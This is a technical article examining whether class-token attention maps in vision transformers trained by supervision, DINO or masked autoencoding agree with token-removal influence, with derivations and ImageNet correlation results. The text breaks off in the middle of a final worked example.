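# Class-token attention as a substitute for token-removal influence in vision transformers trained by supervision, DINO and masked autoencoding

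## Attention maps, token removal and the three training objectives

A vision transformer is a neural network that classifies an image by cutting it into square patches and passing information between them through a mechanism called attention. It also processes one extra unit, the class token ([CLS]), which gathers information from the patches and usually feeds the classifier. Each layer computes how much weight the class token gives to each patch. Laying these weights over the image produces a heat map called an attention map, which many people read as showing what the prediction depends on.

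A more direct way to measure a patch's influence on the prediction is to remove the patch, run the network again and see how far the predicted probability falls. Doing this for every patch takes about two hundred runs per image, while the attention map takes one. The map could replace these runs if the two measures reliably agreed. How well they agree seems to vary with the training method, which is either supervised training on labelled images or one of two methods that use unlabelled images, DINO and masked autoencoding (MAE).

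### From pixels to a prediction

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) applied the transformer, by then the standard design for language models, to images with as few changes as possible. The most relevant version here is ViT-B/16, where B stands for the "base" size and 16 is the patch width in pixels.

The network divides a 224 × 224 pixel colour image into 14 rows of 14 patches, 196 in all. Each patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers, which a learned linear map turns into a vector of the same length. The network adds a position vector to each patch vector to mark the patch's place in the grid. It then puts a class token at the front of the sequence, and the resulting 197 tokens pass through twelve layers. The class token starts as the same learned vector for every image, so anything it holds about a particular image at the end must have come from the patches.

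Each layer begins with attention. Three learned linear maps give every token a query, a key and a value, each of them a vector. The dot product of the class token's query with the key of patch $j$ is a score for that pair, and a function called the softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one:

$$a_j = \frac{\exp(q_{\text{cls}} \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m=0}^{196} \exp(q_{\text{cls}} \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d})}$$

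Index 0 is the class token, and $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors. The class token's output is the weighted sum of all the values, $\sum_j a_j v_j$. The patches are updated the same way, with their own queries, so information also moves between patches. Each layer of ViT-B/16 runs this computation in twelve parallel "heads", each with its own queries, keys and values of length 64. It then joins the twelve results and mixes them with one more linear map. With twelve heads in each of twelve layers, the model produces 144 sets of class-token weights per image.

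After attention comes a small two-layer network (an MLP) that works on each token separately. Around both parts runs a skip connection: the layer adds each part's output to what was already there. With $z$ for the tokens and LN for a normalising step that rescales each vector, a layer computes

$$z' = \text{MSA}(\text{LN}(z)) + z, \qquad z_{\text{new}} = \text{MLP}(\text{LN}(z')) + z'$$

where MSA is the multi-head attention just described. Before the final normalisation, then, the class token is a running total: its starting vector plus twenty-four additions, two per layer. The last layer's attention supplies one of the twenty-four.

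The readout is the part of the final layer that the classifier uses. Dosovitskiy and colleagues used the class token. They also tried averaging the 196 patch tokens, which did very badly at first because of the learning rate. Once they changed it, the two readouts worked about equally well. Some systems use both, joining the class token to a pooled version of the patch tokens. The choice matters because the class token's attention weights in the last layer change only the class token, so they have no effect on a classifier that uses the average of the patch tokens.

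### What counts as an attention map

By convention, an attention map is the set of attention weights from the class token to the 196 patches in the last layer, averaged over the heads. Many published maps are computed differently. The pictures in Dosovitskiy and colleagues' paper come from attention rollout, which averages the heads in every layer and then multiplies the weight matrices of all the layers together, to account for the mixing of tokens across layers. *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (Caron, Touvron and colleagues, 2021), which introduced DINO, uses only the last layer but shows the heads separately, and its side-by-side pictures of DINO and a supervised model show each model's best head. A best-head picture can look quite different from a head-averaged one, and choosing the best head requires knowing in advance where the object is.

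A less visible choice is how to handle the weight that the class token gives to itself. Przewięźlikowski, Balestriero and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond [cls]*, measured that weight separately from the spread of attention over the patches. Most heat maps leave it out because it has no place in the grid. Two maps from the same layer of the same network can then rank the patches differently if one of them rescales each head's patch weights to sum to one before averaging the heads. Rescaling after averaging doesn't affect the ranking. Suppose there are only two patches, A and B, and two heads. One head puts 0.90 on the class token, 0.08 on A and 0.02 on B; the other puts 0.10 on the class token, 0.30 on A and 0.60 on B. The plain average favours B, by 0.31 to 0.19. If each head is rescaled first, the average favours A, by 0.57 to 0.43.

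### Token influence and its price

The competing measurement has a simpler definition. Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, define the influence of patch token $k$ as

$$\Delta_k = p(\text{correct class, all tokens}) - p(\text{correct class, token } k \text{ removed})$$

If the network gives "corgi" a probability of 0.90 with the whole image and 0.84 without patch 57, the influence of patch 57 is 0.06. Unlike an attention weight, influence can be negative, which happens when removing the patch raises the probability. Scoring each input by removing it alone is called leave-one-out, and is much older than vision transformers.

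Removing a token here means dropping it from the sequence. A transformer accepts sequences of any length, and the other 195 patches keep their position vectors, so nothing has to fill the gap. With a network that needs a complete grid of pixels, one has to paint over the patch instead, for example in grey. The output may then change because of the grey square itself, not only because the patch's content is gone. Researchers call the resulting error missingness bias.

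Removing a single patch seldom changes a model's prediction much. Kang and colleagues found that removing the most influential patch lowered the correct class's probability by 0.06 on average for the supervised model, 0.05 for DINO and 0.03 for MAE. They measured this on images that all three models classified correctly.

Measuring token influence takes one run with every token in place plus one for each patch, or 197 runs per image for ViT-B/16. Caron and colleagues timed that model at 312 images per second on an Nvidia V100, a data-centre graphics card. At that speed, the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, the standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, take under three minutes for attention maps and just under nine hours for token influence, which is inconvenient but feasible. With patches 8 pixels wide, there are 784 patches and the model processes only 63 images per second,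 so attention maps take about 13 minutes and token influence takes a little over seven days. That is manageable for a laboratory auditing one model once, but probably not for someone who wants a score for every image passing through a working system.

### What each objective requires of the class token

All three kinds of model can use exactly the same ViT-B/16 architecture. They differ in their training objectives, particularly in whether the objective directly trains the class token's output.

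In supervised training, the simplest case, a classifier takes the class token's output, and the loss penalises it for giving the correct label a low probability. Reducing the loss requires the class token to collect information that separates the labelled classes. That information doesn't have to come from the object. If a certain bird reliably appears with water in the training photographs, the class token can use the water as evidence for that bird's label.

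DINO (the name comes from "self-distillation with no labels") uses two copies of the network, a student and a teacher. From each image the procedure cuts two large crops, which typically cover more than half of it, and several small ones that cover less than half. The student processes all the crops, the teacher only the large ones. Each copy passes its class token through a further small network, the projection head, which outputs a probability distribution over 65,536 categories that have no names and no assigned meaning. The student then learns to reproduce the teacher's distribution for a different crop of the same image. In symbols, training minimises

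$$\sum_{x \,\in\, \text{large crops}} \;\; \sum_{x' \neq x} H\big(P_{\text{teacher}}(x),\, P_{\text{student}}(x')\big)$$

where $x'$ runs over all the other crops and $H$ is the cross-entropy, which is large when the student gives low probability to what the teacher rates highly. Only the student learns by gradient descent. The teacher's weights are a slow moving average of the student's.

The two copies could match each other trivially by giving the same output for every image. Caron and colleagues prevent this by subtracting a running average from the teacher's output and sharpening the result. The student's class token then has to extract, from a small part of a photograph, information that also identifies the large view. Like supervised training, DINO applies its loss to the class token, but its target comes from another view of the same image instead of a human label.

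Masked autoencoding instead trains a model to reconstruct hidden parts of an image. In *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*, He, Chen and colleagues (2021) hide a random 75% of an image's 196 patches, leaving 49. The main network, the encoder, processes only those 49. A smaller network, the decoder, then takes the encoded patches and placeholders for the hidden ones, and predicts the missing pixels. The loss is the mean squared error on the hidden patches. The decoder is discarded after training.

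Masked autoencoding doesn't need a class token. He and colleagues include one as an "auxiliary dummy token" so that the network fits the standard design if it is later used as a classifier. Przewięźlikowski and colleagues point out that no objective applies to the class token's output during this training. Some training signal still reaches the token because the patch tokens can attend to it, but no term in the loss rewards it for summarising the image or for telling important patches from unimportant ones.

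### Adding a classifier to DINO and MAE

Token influence is a change in the probability of a class, and neither DINO nor MAE produces class probabilities, so measuring it in these models requires adding a classifier. Two common ways to do this are linear probing, which freezes the network and trains a single linear layer on its output, and fine-tuning, which continues training the whole network on labels.

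The choice between training a linear layer on a frozen network and fine-tuning the whole network affects accuracy moderately for DINO and greatly for MAE. Caron and colleagues report that DINO with ViT-B/16 reaches 78.2% on ImageNet with a linear layer and 82.8% after fine-tuning. He and colleagues report 68.0% and 83.6% for MAE with the same size of network, so people who want a good MAE classifier generally fine-tune. The resulting network started from MAE but finished under a label loss, which may have changed its attention map. If the network is frozen instead, the attention map stays exactly as the label-free training left it, whichever classifier is added, but the token influences depend on that classifier.

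The readout can also change at this point. He et al. found that MAE works about as well with averaged patch tokens as with the class token, and the official fine-tuning script, *main finetune*, averages the patch tokens by default. An "MAE model" in a published comparison could therefore be any of several networks, and in some of them the classifier never reads the class token. Kang et al. don't specify how they obtained the ImageNet classifiers for their DINO and MAE models, or which layer and heads their attention maps come from. Both omissions make their results harder to interpret.

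### Why people read attention maps as explanations

Part of the appeal is that attention weights look like an answer already. They are positive, they sum to one, and they come from inside the network. Dosovitskiy and colleagues were already remarking in 2020 that their model attended to regions relevant to the classification. The pictures that made the habit popular came from DINO a year later. Caron and colleagues showed last-layer maps in which the class token's weights traced the outlines of animals and objects, although the network had never received a label. Different heads picked out different things, among them a small flag and some partly hidden bushes. (Some of the sharpness comes from the grid: these pictures used 8-pixel patches on enlarged images, 3,600 patches instead of 196.)

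"Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers" also measures how closely the attention maps match the objects' outlines. It keeps the patches holding 60% of each map's total weight and compares their shape with a hand-drawn outline of the object. The comparison uses the Jaccard index, which is the area two shapes share divided by the area they cover together. On the PASCAL VOC 2012 photographs, a small ViT with 16-pixel patches scored 45.9 out of 100 with DINO training, 27.3 with supervised training and 22.0 with random weights. Two other label-free methods, MoCo-v2 and BYOL, did about as well as DINO, so the effect isn't specific to DINO.

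Recent work still repeats the result. *Unsupervised Transformer Pre-Training for Images* (2025) gives the same figures of 45.9 and 27.3, and *Foundations and Models in Modern Computer Vision* (2025) calls the resemblance to segmentation maps especially surprising. In *Know Your Attention Maps*, Hanna and Borth (2025) build a method that uses class-token attention to outline objects, which is sensible. They also say that such maps offer insight into how the models reach decisions, and cite DINO in support.

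That second step doesn't follow from the pictures. Caron and colleagues compared attention with the outlines of objects, not with the effect of any patch on any prediction, and the network in the pictures had no classes to predict. The supervised network's maps fit the objects only a little better than those of a random network, yet it classified 79.8% of ImageNet images correctly, against 77.0% for DINO with a linear layer. Evidently a network can recognise objects well without object-shaped attention in its last layer. Testing whether either network's attention marks the patches that its predictions depend on would require measuring attention and the patches' effects on predictions for the same images.

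Such comparisons usually use Pearson's correlation coefficient, which measures how closely paired values follow a straight line. It is 1 for a perfect rising line, 0 for no linear relation, and −1 for a perfect falling line. A few extreme values can change it substantially. Rank correlation replaces each value with its rank before making the same kind of comparison, so it measures how closely two maps agree on the order of the patches, regardless of how far apart the values are. Kang and colleagues used Pearson's coefficient and found a weak correlation for the supervised model and a strong one for DINO.

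## What the equations say about when attention and removal agree

A transformer's design does not guarantee that attention and token influence will agree, so their correlation can be weak in one model and strong in another. A network with a single attention layer shows why, because an exact formula gives the effect of removing a token in terms of its attention weight and one other quantity, which attention maps leave out. Real networks depart from this formula in several ways, most of which further weaken the link between attention and influence.

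### One attention layer and a linear classifier

Suppose the network has one attention layer with one head and no skip connection, and a linear classifier uses the class token's output. That output is $\sum_i a_i v_i$, the sum of the tokens' value vectors weighted by attention. To score a class, the classifier takes the dot product of this output with a vector $w$ that it has learned for that class. The dot product of a sum is the sum of the dot products, so the class score is

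$$S = \sum_i a_i s_i, \qquad s_i = w \cdot v_i$$

where $s_i$ is the evidence for the class in token $i$. Since the attention weights sum to one, $S$ is a weighted average of the evidence, not a total.

When token $k$ leaves the sequence, the softmax loses one term from its denominator and the other numerators stay as they were. Each remaining weight therefore grows from $a_i$ to $a_i/(1-a_k)$, and the score becomes $(S - a_k s_k)/(1-a_k)$. Subtracting this from the original score gives the fall caused by the removal:

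$$S - S_{\text{without } k} = \frac{a_k\,(s_k - S)}{1 - a_k}$$

Removal therefore measures attention multiplied by how far the token's evidence exceeds the average. A patch whose evidence is exactly average has no influence, however much attention it gets, because removing it shifts its weight to the other patches, whose evidence has the same average. A patch whose evidence is below average has negative influence.

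The result is well known in work on language models, where it helps decide which earlier tokens a model can drop from memory. Goel, Park and colleagues (2025), in *CAOTE*, prove it for the whole output vector, with $v_k$ and the attention output in place of $s_k$ and $S$, and score each token by the length of the resulting change. That suits their purpose, but the length also includes changes in directions that don't affect the class in question. Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models*, derive the version used here, with a single number per token.

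As an example, take a photograph of a corgi beside a tennis ball, cut into just four patches, and ignore the class token's attention to itself. The same attention weights serve for both classes, but the evidence differs. (The dog counts a little towards "tennis ball" because, let's say, dogs and tennis balls often appeared together in the training photographs.)

| Patch | Attention | Evidence for "corgi" | Fall in "corgi" score if removed | Evidence for "tennis ball" | Fall in "tennis ball" score if removed |
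|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog's face | 0.5 | 4 | 1.00 | 2 | −0.20 |
| Dog's body | 0.3 | 3 | 0 | 2 | −0.09 |
| Ball | 0.1 | 1 | −0.22 | 6 | 0.42 |
| Grass | 0.1 | 0 | −0.33 | 0 | −0.24 |

The "corgi" score is 3.0. Removing the face lowers it to 2.0, removing the body leaves it unchanged, and removing the ball or the grass raises it. Attention and removal rank the patches the same way, except that the ball and the grass tie in attention, and Pearson's correlation between the two columns is 0.95. The "tennis ball" score is 2.2. Removing the dog's face, the most attended patch, raises it to 2.4, and only removing the ball lowers it. The correlation is now −0.46, although the attention map is the same.

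Attention and removal agree in this simple network only if evidence rises with attention. Even then, the formula guarantees the same order only among patches with above-average evidence, though it also guarantees that these patches rank above the rest. For patches with below-average evidence, more attention makes the influence more negative, so the two rankings may or may not match. An attention map could therefore identify the few most influential patches well but rank the rest of the image poorly. If the class token spreads its attention evenly, the map is flat and the ranking by removal depends only on the evidence.

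Multiplying attention by evidence can still misrank tokens unless the average evidence, $S$, is subtracted first. In the tennis ball case, $a_i s_i$ is 1.0 for the dog's face and 0.6 for the ball, so the product still ranks the wrong patch first. Leemann and colleagues correctly derive $a_i(s_i - S)$ as the effect of fading a token out slightly, but in the last step they mistakenly drop $S$ because it is the same for every token. Each token multiplies $S$ by a different weight, so dropping it can change the ranking. *Contribution Weights* (Cunningham and Muça Cirone, 2026) instead weights attention by the size and direction of the value vectors. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (Kang, Han and colleagues, 2026) trains a predictor of removal effects on the attention from every layer and head.

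With several heads, each head $h$ has its own weights and its own evidence, and the total fall is the sum of the heads' separate falls:

$$S - S_{\text{without } k} = \sum_h \frac{a_k^{(h)}\big(s_k^{(h)} - S^{(h)}\big)}{1 - a_k^{(h)}}$$

The usual attention map averages the $a_k^{(h)}$ over heads first, so it no longer pairs each weight with its evidence. A head whose output doesn't affect the classifier's score has zero evidence for every token but contributes as much to the map as any other head. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2024) analyses a text classifier of this form, with one layer and several heads, and points out that averaging over heads and taking the maximum can give very different explanations of the same prediction. It also shows that the gradient, which measures how the score responds to tiny changes in a token, contains the same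 difference between a token's value and the weighted average of all the values. Lopardo and colleagues consider the classifier's weights the most useful part. These weights affect both gradients and removal but never appear in an attention map.

### What a real network adds

One problem, already present in the tennis ball example, is that the network computes a single set of attention weights for all 1,000 ImageNet classes. Those weights are also never negative, so a patch that counts against a class looks the same on the map as one that counts in favour. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) addresses this by combining attention with class-specific gradients and relevance scores to produce a different map for each class. Plain attention can agree with token influence for the predicted class only if the class token mostly attends to patches that support that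 class. That may well be true of many photographs with one large object, but it is less likely when a picture contains two labelled objects.

Token influence is measured as a fall in probability, which responds weakly to the score when the model is already confident. With two classes, a lead of 5 points over the other class gives a probability of 0.993, and losing one point reduces it to 0.982. A lead of 1 point gives 0.731, and losing that point reduces it to 0.5, a fall about twenty times as large. This may partly explain why removing even the most influential patch made so little difference in the tests by Kang and colleagues.

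Within one image, two classes and a saturated probability would distort the sizes of the influences but keep their order. With more classes, the order can change too. For small changes, the fall in the probability of class $c$ is approximately

$$\Delta p_c \approx p_c\Big(\Delta S_c - \sum_j p_j\, \Delta S_j\Big)$$

where $\Delta S_j$ is the fall in the score of class $j$ and the sum covers all classes. A patch of fur might support "corgi" and five other breeds equally. Removing it lowers all six scores together, and the probability of "corgi" hardly moves if those six classes held nearly all the probability to begin with. Measuring the score instead of the probability avoids this, at the cost of counting evidence that doesn't help to tell the classes apart.

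Skip connections cause a different difficulty. In ViT-B/16, the class token enters the last layer with everything it has gathered in the previous eleven, and the skip connection carries that total past the attention step. Leaving aside the last MLP and the final normalisation, the class score is

$$S = w \cdot z_{\text{cls}} + \sum_i a_i s_i$$

where $z_{\text{cls}}$ is the class token as it enters the layer. The last layer's attention weights affect only the second term. If the first term supplies nine points of a ten-point score, an attention map describes how the network assembled the remaining point. Removing a patch from the input changes both terms, since the patch also took part in the earlier layers. *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features* (2025) leaves the skip connection out when it compares how much different tokens contribute through the last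 layer's attention. This is reasonable for a question about that layer's output, but it can't show how much the layer matters to the prediction. The normalisation and the MLP, which the equation omits, complicate matters further because they make the effect of each term depend on the other.

The formula also assumes that each token represents its own patch, which may no longer be true by the last layer because the patches have exchanged information in earlier layers. Suppose that in an early layer patch B takes in information from patch A until its token is half A and half B. In the last layer, the class token puts 0.9 of its attention on B and 0.1 on A. Half of what it takes from B came from A, so A supplies 0.1 + 0.45 = 0.55 of the information and B only 0.45. Yet the attention map shows B as nine times as important as A. *Vision Transformers Need Separated Local and Global Information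 Processing* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect a lot of mixing. In a simplified transformer with only attention and skip connections, patches that repeatedly take in information from the class token become harder to distinguish from it. They then carry information about the whole image instead of one place in it. This is a drastic simplification, with no MLPs or learned projections, so the extent of this effect in real models has to be measured.

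Mixing also creates a difference between two operations that are both called removal. The formula above describes blocking the class token's access to token $k$ within a single layer while everything else stays fixed. Token influence, as Kang and colleagues define it, drops the patch before the first layer. All the other tokens then have different queries, keys and values from the second layer on, and the class token may attend to different places. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), which studies the intermediate steps that language models write out, approximates full removal with the single-layer operation and explicitly neglects these later changes. It isn't obvious that they are small in a twelve-layer vision transformer.

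Finally, patches can cover for one another. Some of this happens even in a single layer, because the score is an average. Leemann and colleagues show that a simple transformer without position vectors gives the same output for one token as for any number of copies of it, so removing one copy changes nothing. A less extreme case needs the formula for removing a whole set $R$ of tokens at once:

$$S - S_{\text{without } R} = \frac{\sum_{j \in R} a_j\,(s_j - S)}{1 - \sum_{j \in R} a_j}$$

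This is exact for the linear classifier. *WISH* (Wahba, Iyengar and colleagues, 2026) uses it as an approximation in models that describe images in words, with gradients in place of the evidence. If an object covers 40 patches, each with 0.02 of the attention and evidence of 4, and the background has no evidence, the score is 3.2. Removing a single object patch lowers the score by about 0.016, so the forty falls add up to 0.65, but removing all forty patches at once lowers it by the full 3.2. Removing patches one at a time therefore misses about four fifths of the object's effect. It misses more as the class token concentrates on the object, because the average then approaches the evidence of the object patches.

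In this example, attention better reflects the object's overall importance, although attention and removal rank the patches in the same order. Redundancy distorts the ranking more when it is uneven, for instance when a dog has two visible ears and one tail. The tail may then have more influence than either ear, even if all three get the same attention and carry the same evidence, because deeper layers can recover "ear" from the remaining ear when one is removed. *AtMan* (2023), which explains predictions by turning down attention to parts of the input, found that turning down similar tokens together worked better than masking them one at a time. A disagreement between attention and leave-one-out scores therefore doesn't necessarily mean that attention is wrong.

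### A classifier that averages the patch tokens

All of this assumes that the classifier uses the class token. For a classifier that uses only the average of the patch tokens, a few lines of algebra prove that the class token's attention in the last layer has no effect on the output. Write $A_{ji}$ for the weight that token $j$ gives to token $i$ in the last layer. Patch $j$ leaves the attention step as

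$$z'_j = z_j + \sum_i A_{ji}\, v_i$$

which contains only patch $j$'s own row of weights, computed from patch $j$'s own query. The class token's weights are a separate row, $A_{\text{cls},i}$, and they appear only in the update of the class token. The MLP and the normalisation that follow treat each token separately, so nothing passes from the class token to the patches after that point. The classifier then averages the patches and discards the class token. One could replace the class token's attention with random numbers in that layer, and every prediction would stay the same to the last decimal.

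*Spatial Priors via Space Filling Curves* (2026) also distinguishes a class-token classifier, which needs only the class token's attention row in the last layer, from an averaging classifier, which uses the attention of all the tokens. *Maximizing the Position Embedding for Vision Transformers with Global Average Pooling* (2025) counts this difference as a reduction in computation, because a network that averages its patches needn't compute attention between a class token and the patches.

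The argument covers only the last layer. In that layer, the patches still use the class token's key and value, so the class token's attention in earlier layers can affect the output through the patches. The argument also doesn't rule out a correlation. The class token may attend to the object, and the classifier may depend on the object, for related reasons that stem from features they both use. But such a correlation would be indirect, and there would be little reason to expect it to persist if the training method or data changed.

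For this kind of classifier there is a more direct thing to measure. If $e_j$ is the dot product of $w$ with the final token of patch $j$, the class score is the plain average of the $e_j$, and *Rethinking Global Average Pooling* (2026) describes how to lay these values over the image as a map for each class. The removal formula applies with every weight equal to 1/196. Leaving patch $k$ out of the average therefore lowers the score by $(e_k - S)/195$, and the evidence alone determines the ranking. (This again ignores the patch's effect on other tokens in earlier layers.)

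In a linear classifier that uses both sources, such as the one in *Token Pruning Needs a Protected Sink Token* (2026), the score is the sum of one part from each source, and last-layer class-token attention affects only the class token's part. How much each part contributes depends on the classifier's learned weights. MAE classifiers come with either readout, so if a comparison doesn't specify which one was used, readers can't tell whether its attention maps had any connection to the predictions.

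### Attention rollout

Attention rollout is the best-known attempt to deal with depth. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, start from the two problems of mixing and skip connections. With $W_l$ for the head-averaged attention matrix of layer $l$, they mix in the identity matrix $I$ to represent the skip connection before multiplying the $L$ layers together:

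$$\hat{A}_l = \tfrac{1}{2} W_l + \tfrac{1}{2} I, \qquad R = \hat{A}_L\, \hat{A}_{L-1} \cdots \hat{A}_1$$

The class token's row of $R$ is the rollout map, which gives the probability that a random walk ends on each patch. The walk starts at the class token in the top layer and moves down one layer at a time. At each step it stays on the same token with probability one half, and otherwise jumps to a token chosen according to the attention weights. In the example with patches A and B, rollout adds up the routes through B and recovers the shares of 0.55 and 0.45, apart from any probability that stays on the class token.

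Rollout makes strong assumptions. It treats attention weights as the proportions in which information mixes, regardless of the value vectors, and gives the skip connection exactly half the weight in every layer and every image. It ignores the MLPs. It also treats all heads alike, which Erel, Dünkel and colleagues (2025), in *Attention (as Discrete-Time Markov) Chains*, consider reasonable only if the heads don't differ very much. They also show that, for a single attention matrix, adding the identity slows a long random walk but doesn't change where it ends up. A rollout map is a product of non-negative matrices, so it still has no sign, and it is still the same for every class. Rollout addresses two of the gaps between attention and removal, but not the evidence term in the formula.

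Rollout can still help a good deal. Abnar and Zuidema trained a small six-layer transformer to predict whether the next verb in a sentence is singular or plural. They replaced each word in turn with an "unknown" marker and recorded how much the probability of the right answer changed. Across 2,000 sentences, the average rank correlation between these changes and the class token's attention was 0.69 in the first layer but only 0.29 in the last, which is consistent with mixing being the cause. Rollout through all six layers reached 0.71. For DistilBERT, a larger pretrained model, they compared attention with gradients instead, using sentiment classification of film reviews. The correlation was 0.13 for rollout and 0.09 for plain attention, both too low to be of much use. Abnar and Zuidema warn that rollout rests on many simplifying assumptions.

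They also propose a variant called attention flow, which treats the weights as pipe capacities and computes the maximum flow from each input token to the class token. It did about as well as rollout on the verb task but is much slower. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* left it out of its experiments for that reason, and criticized the original tests of both methods for comparing them only with plain attention.

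### Conditions for agreement

The training objective could affect every condition below except the choice of readout. None of these conditions is necessary, since attention and influence can also correlate through a shared cause, but each condition that fails removes a reason to expect them to agree.

- The classifier uses the class token, alone or together with the patch tokens. The code settles this.
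- Attention in the last layer supplies a large part of what the classifier uses, and the skip connection carries comparatively little past it.
- Patch tokens in the last layer still mainly describe their own patches.
- Patches that get more attention carry more evidence for the class in question. In particular, the class token doesn't put much weight on patches that are neutral or count against that class.
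- The heads attend to much the same patches, or carry similar evidence about them, so that averaging their weights loses little.
- No patch has a close substitute elsewhere in the image that would hide the effect of removing it, or else all the important patches have substitutes to about the same degree.
- The model isn't so confident that removing a patch barely changes the probability. This affects the sizes of the influences more than their order, so it should disturb Pearson's correlation more than rank correlation.

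## A direct comparison on ImageNet, and what its correlations measure

Kang and colleagues made the most direct comparison of attention and token influence across supervised, DINO and MAE models. Their main aim was to detect spurious correlations, cases in which a model relies on something that merely tends to accompany the object, such as a watermark or a type of background. Measuring token influence was the computationally demanding part of their method, so they tested whether attention maps could replace it. Attention was a fairly good substitute for DINO and a poor one for the supervised model, while the result for MAE depended on the images. However, the test compares one summary number per image, so the correlations are weaker evidence about the maps themselves than they might seem.

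### Two indices for every image

All three models are ViT-B/16. The images come from ImageNet's validation set, which includes hand-drawn boxes around the labelled objects. Kang and colleagues left out 11,221 images whose box nearly fills the frame, since these have hardly any background to compare with the object. All three models classify 26,317 of the remaining images correctly, and at least one model gets the other 12,458 wrong. Each model classifies some of those 12,458 correctly. For example, a model with 80% accuracy on the 38,775 images would make about 7,750 mistakes, so it would be right on more than a third of the 12,458.

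Removing every patch in turn from all these images takes about 23 million runs for the three models together. Attention maps take about 116,000.

The box divides the patches into a set inside, $B_{\text{in}}$, and a set outside, $B_{\text{out}}$, with $n_{\text{in}}$ and $n_{\text{out}}$ members. Given a map with a score $z_i$ for each patch, two ratios compare the sets. The Average Token Spuriosity Index (A-TSI) compares their means, and the Maximum Token Spuriosity Index (M-TSI) compares their highest scores:

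$$\text{A-TSI} = \frac{\frac{1}{n_{\text{out}}}\sum_{i \in B_{\text{out}}} z_i}{\frac{1}{n_{\text{in}}}\sum_{i \in B_{\text{in}}} z_i}, \qquad \text{M-TSI} = \frac{\max_{i \in B_{\text{out}}} z_i}{\max_{i \in B_{\text{in}}} z_i}$$

A value below 1 means that patches inside the box matter more than background patches, and a value above 1 means the reverse. The two indices can disagree. Suppose removing a patch inside the box lowers the probability by 0.002 on average and by 0.05 at most, while removing one outside lowers it by 0.0005 on average and by 0.06 at most. A-TSI is then 0.25 and M-TSI is 1.2. A watermark could produce this pattern, because one or two background patches would have a large influence and the rest almost none.

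With token influence as the score, the average indices on the 26,317 correctly classified images were:

| Patches in the box | A-TSI, supervised | A-TSI, DINO | A-TSI, MAE | M-TSI, supervised | M-TSI, DINO | M-TSI, MAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | 0.37 | 0.26 | 0.41 | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.86 |
| 41–80 | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| 81–120 | 0.57 | 0.34 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.67 |
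| 121–160 | 0.64 | 0.37 | 0.71 | 0.51 | 0.24 | 0.57 |
| All | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.35 | 0.68 |

DINO has the lowest values in every row, which Kang and colleagues take as a sign that it relies less on the background. They suspect its student-and-teacher training is the reason. On the other 12,458 images the gap nearly closes, with an average M-TSI of 0.94 for the supervised model, 0.83 for DINO and 0.84 for MAE. Both indices also vary with box size, in opposite directions, which complicates the comparison with attention.

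### How well attention reproduces the indices

To test the substitution, Kang and colleagues recalculated A-TSI and M-TSI using the same boxes but with attention weights in place of token influences. For each index, they then computed Pearson's correlation across images between the removal-based and attention-based values. They did the same with GradCAM, an older method that makes a heat map for a chosen class by weighting a layer's internal values by how strongly the class score responds to them.

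| Map compared with removal | Images | Index | Supervised | DINO | MAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | All three models correct | A-TSI | 0.228 | 0.806 | 0.329 |
| Attention | All three models correct | M-TSI | 0.308 | 0.613 | 0.288 |
| Attention | At least one model wrong | A-TSI | 0.168 | 0.825 | 0.584 |
| Attention | At least one model wrong | M-TSI | 0.235 | 0.591 | 0.395 |
| GradCAM | All three models correct | A-TSI | 0.084 | 0.023 | 0.007 |
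| GradCAM | All three models correct | M-TSI | 0.213 | 0.331 | 0.201 |
| GradCAM | At least one model wrong | A-TSI | −0.006 | 0.035 | −0.001 |
| GradCAM | At least one model wrong | M-TSI | 0.101 | 0.285 | 0.266 |

DINO's lead is large and appears in all four attention rows. With this many images, random variation in which images were sampled would normally change a coefficient by only 0.01 or 0.02.

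The order of the other two models is less clear. Kang and colleagues call the correlation weak for the supervised model and moderate for MAE, but "moderate" fits MAE only on the images that at least one model got wrong. On the correctly classified images, MAE's correlation is slightly higher than the supervised model's by A-TSI and slightly lower by M-TSI. The coefficient also evidently depends a good deal on the choice of images. MAE's A-TSI correlation is 0.26 higher on the images that at least one model got wrong than on the correctly classified ones, a difference more than twice the gap between MAE and the supervised model on the correctly classified images.

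A correlation of 0.806 still allows sizeable errors on single images. DINO's removal-based A-TSI averages 0.33 on the correctly classified images, with a standard deviation of 0.19. The best straight-line prediction from the attention-based index would have a typical error of about 0.11. That would be accurate enough to sort images roughly by how much the model relies on the background, but not to distinguish images with similar reliance. For the supervised model, the typical error would be 0.29, compared with 0.30 from guessing the average for every image.

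Fitting the line for such a prediction also requires token influences for some images. Pearson's coefficient doesn't change if every value of one index is halved or raised by 0.2. So even a perfect correlation wouldn't guarantee that an attention-based index of 1 marks the point where the background starts to outweigh the object.

GradCAM's poor results are a little surprising, since it produces a separate map for each class and plain attention doesn't. Kang and colleagues conclude that it highlights different regions from those identified by token removal and isn't a suitable substitute. That may be right, but the ratio could also explain some of the poor results. GradCAM normally sets negative values to zero, so some maps may have almost nothing inside the box. Dividing by a number close to zero gives an enormous A-TSI, and a few such values can bring Pearson's coefficient close to zero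 even if the maps agree well on most images.

### Matching indices can hide mismatched maps

Correlating the indices makes sense for Kang and colleagues' purpose. They wanted one spuriosity score per image and asked whether a map that takes less compute would give a similar score. But they also suggest that in models like DINO attention maps "may serve as a suitable proxy for token influence maps". The correlation can't establish this claim about the maps themselves, because each index reduces 196 scores to a single ratio and discards where those scores fall inside and outside the box.

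A small example shows how much this can hide. Take an image with six patches, three inside the box and three outside, with a bar marking the edge of the box:

- attention: 4, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1
- influence: 1, 1, 4 | 1, 1, 1

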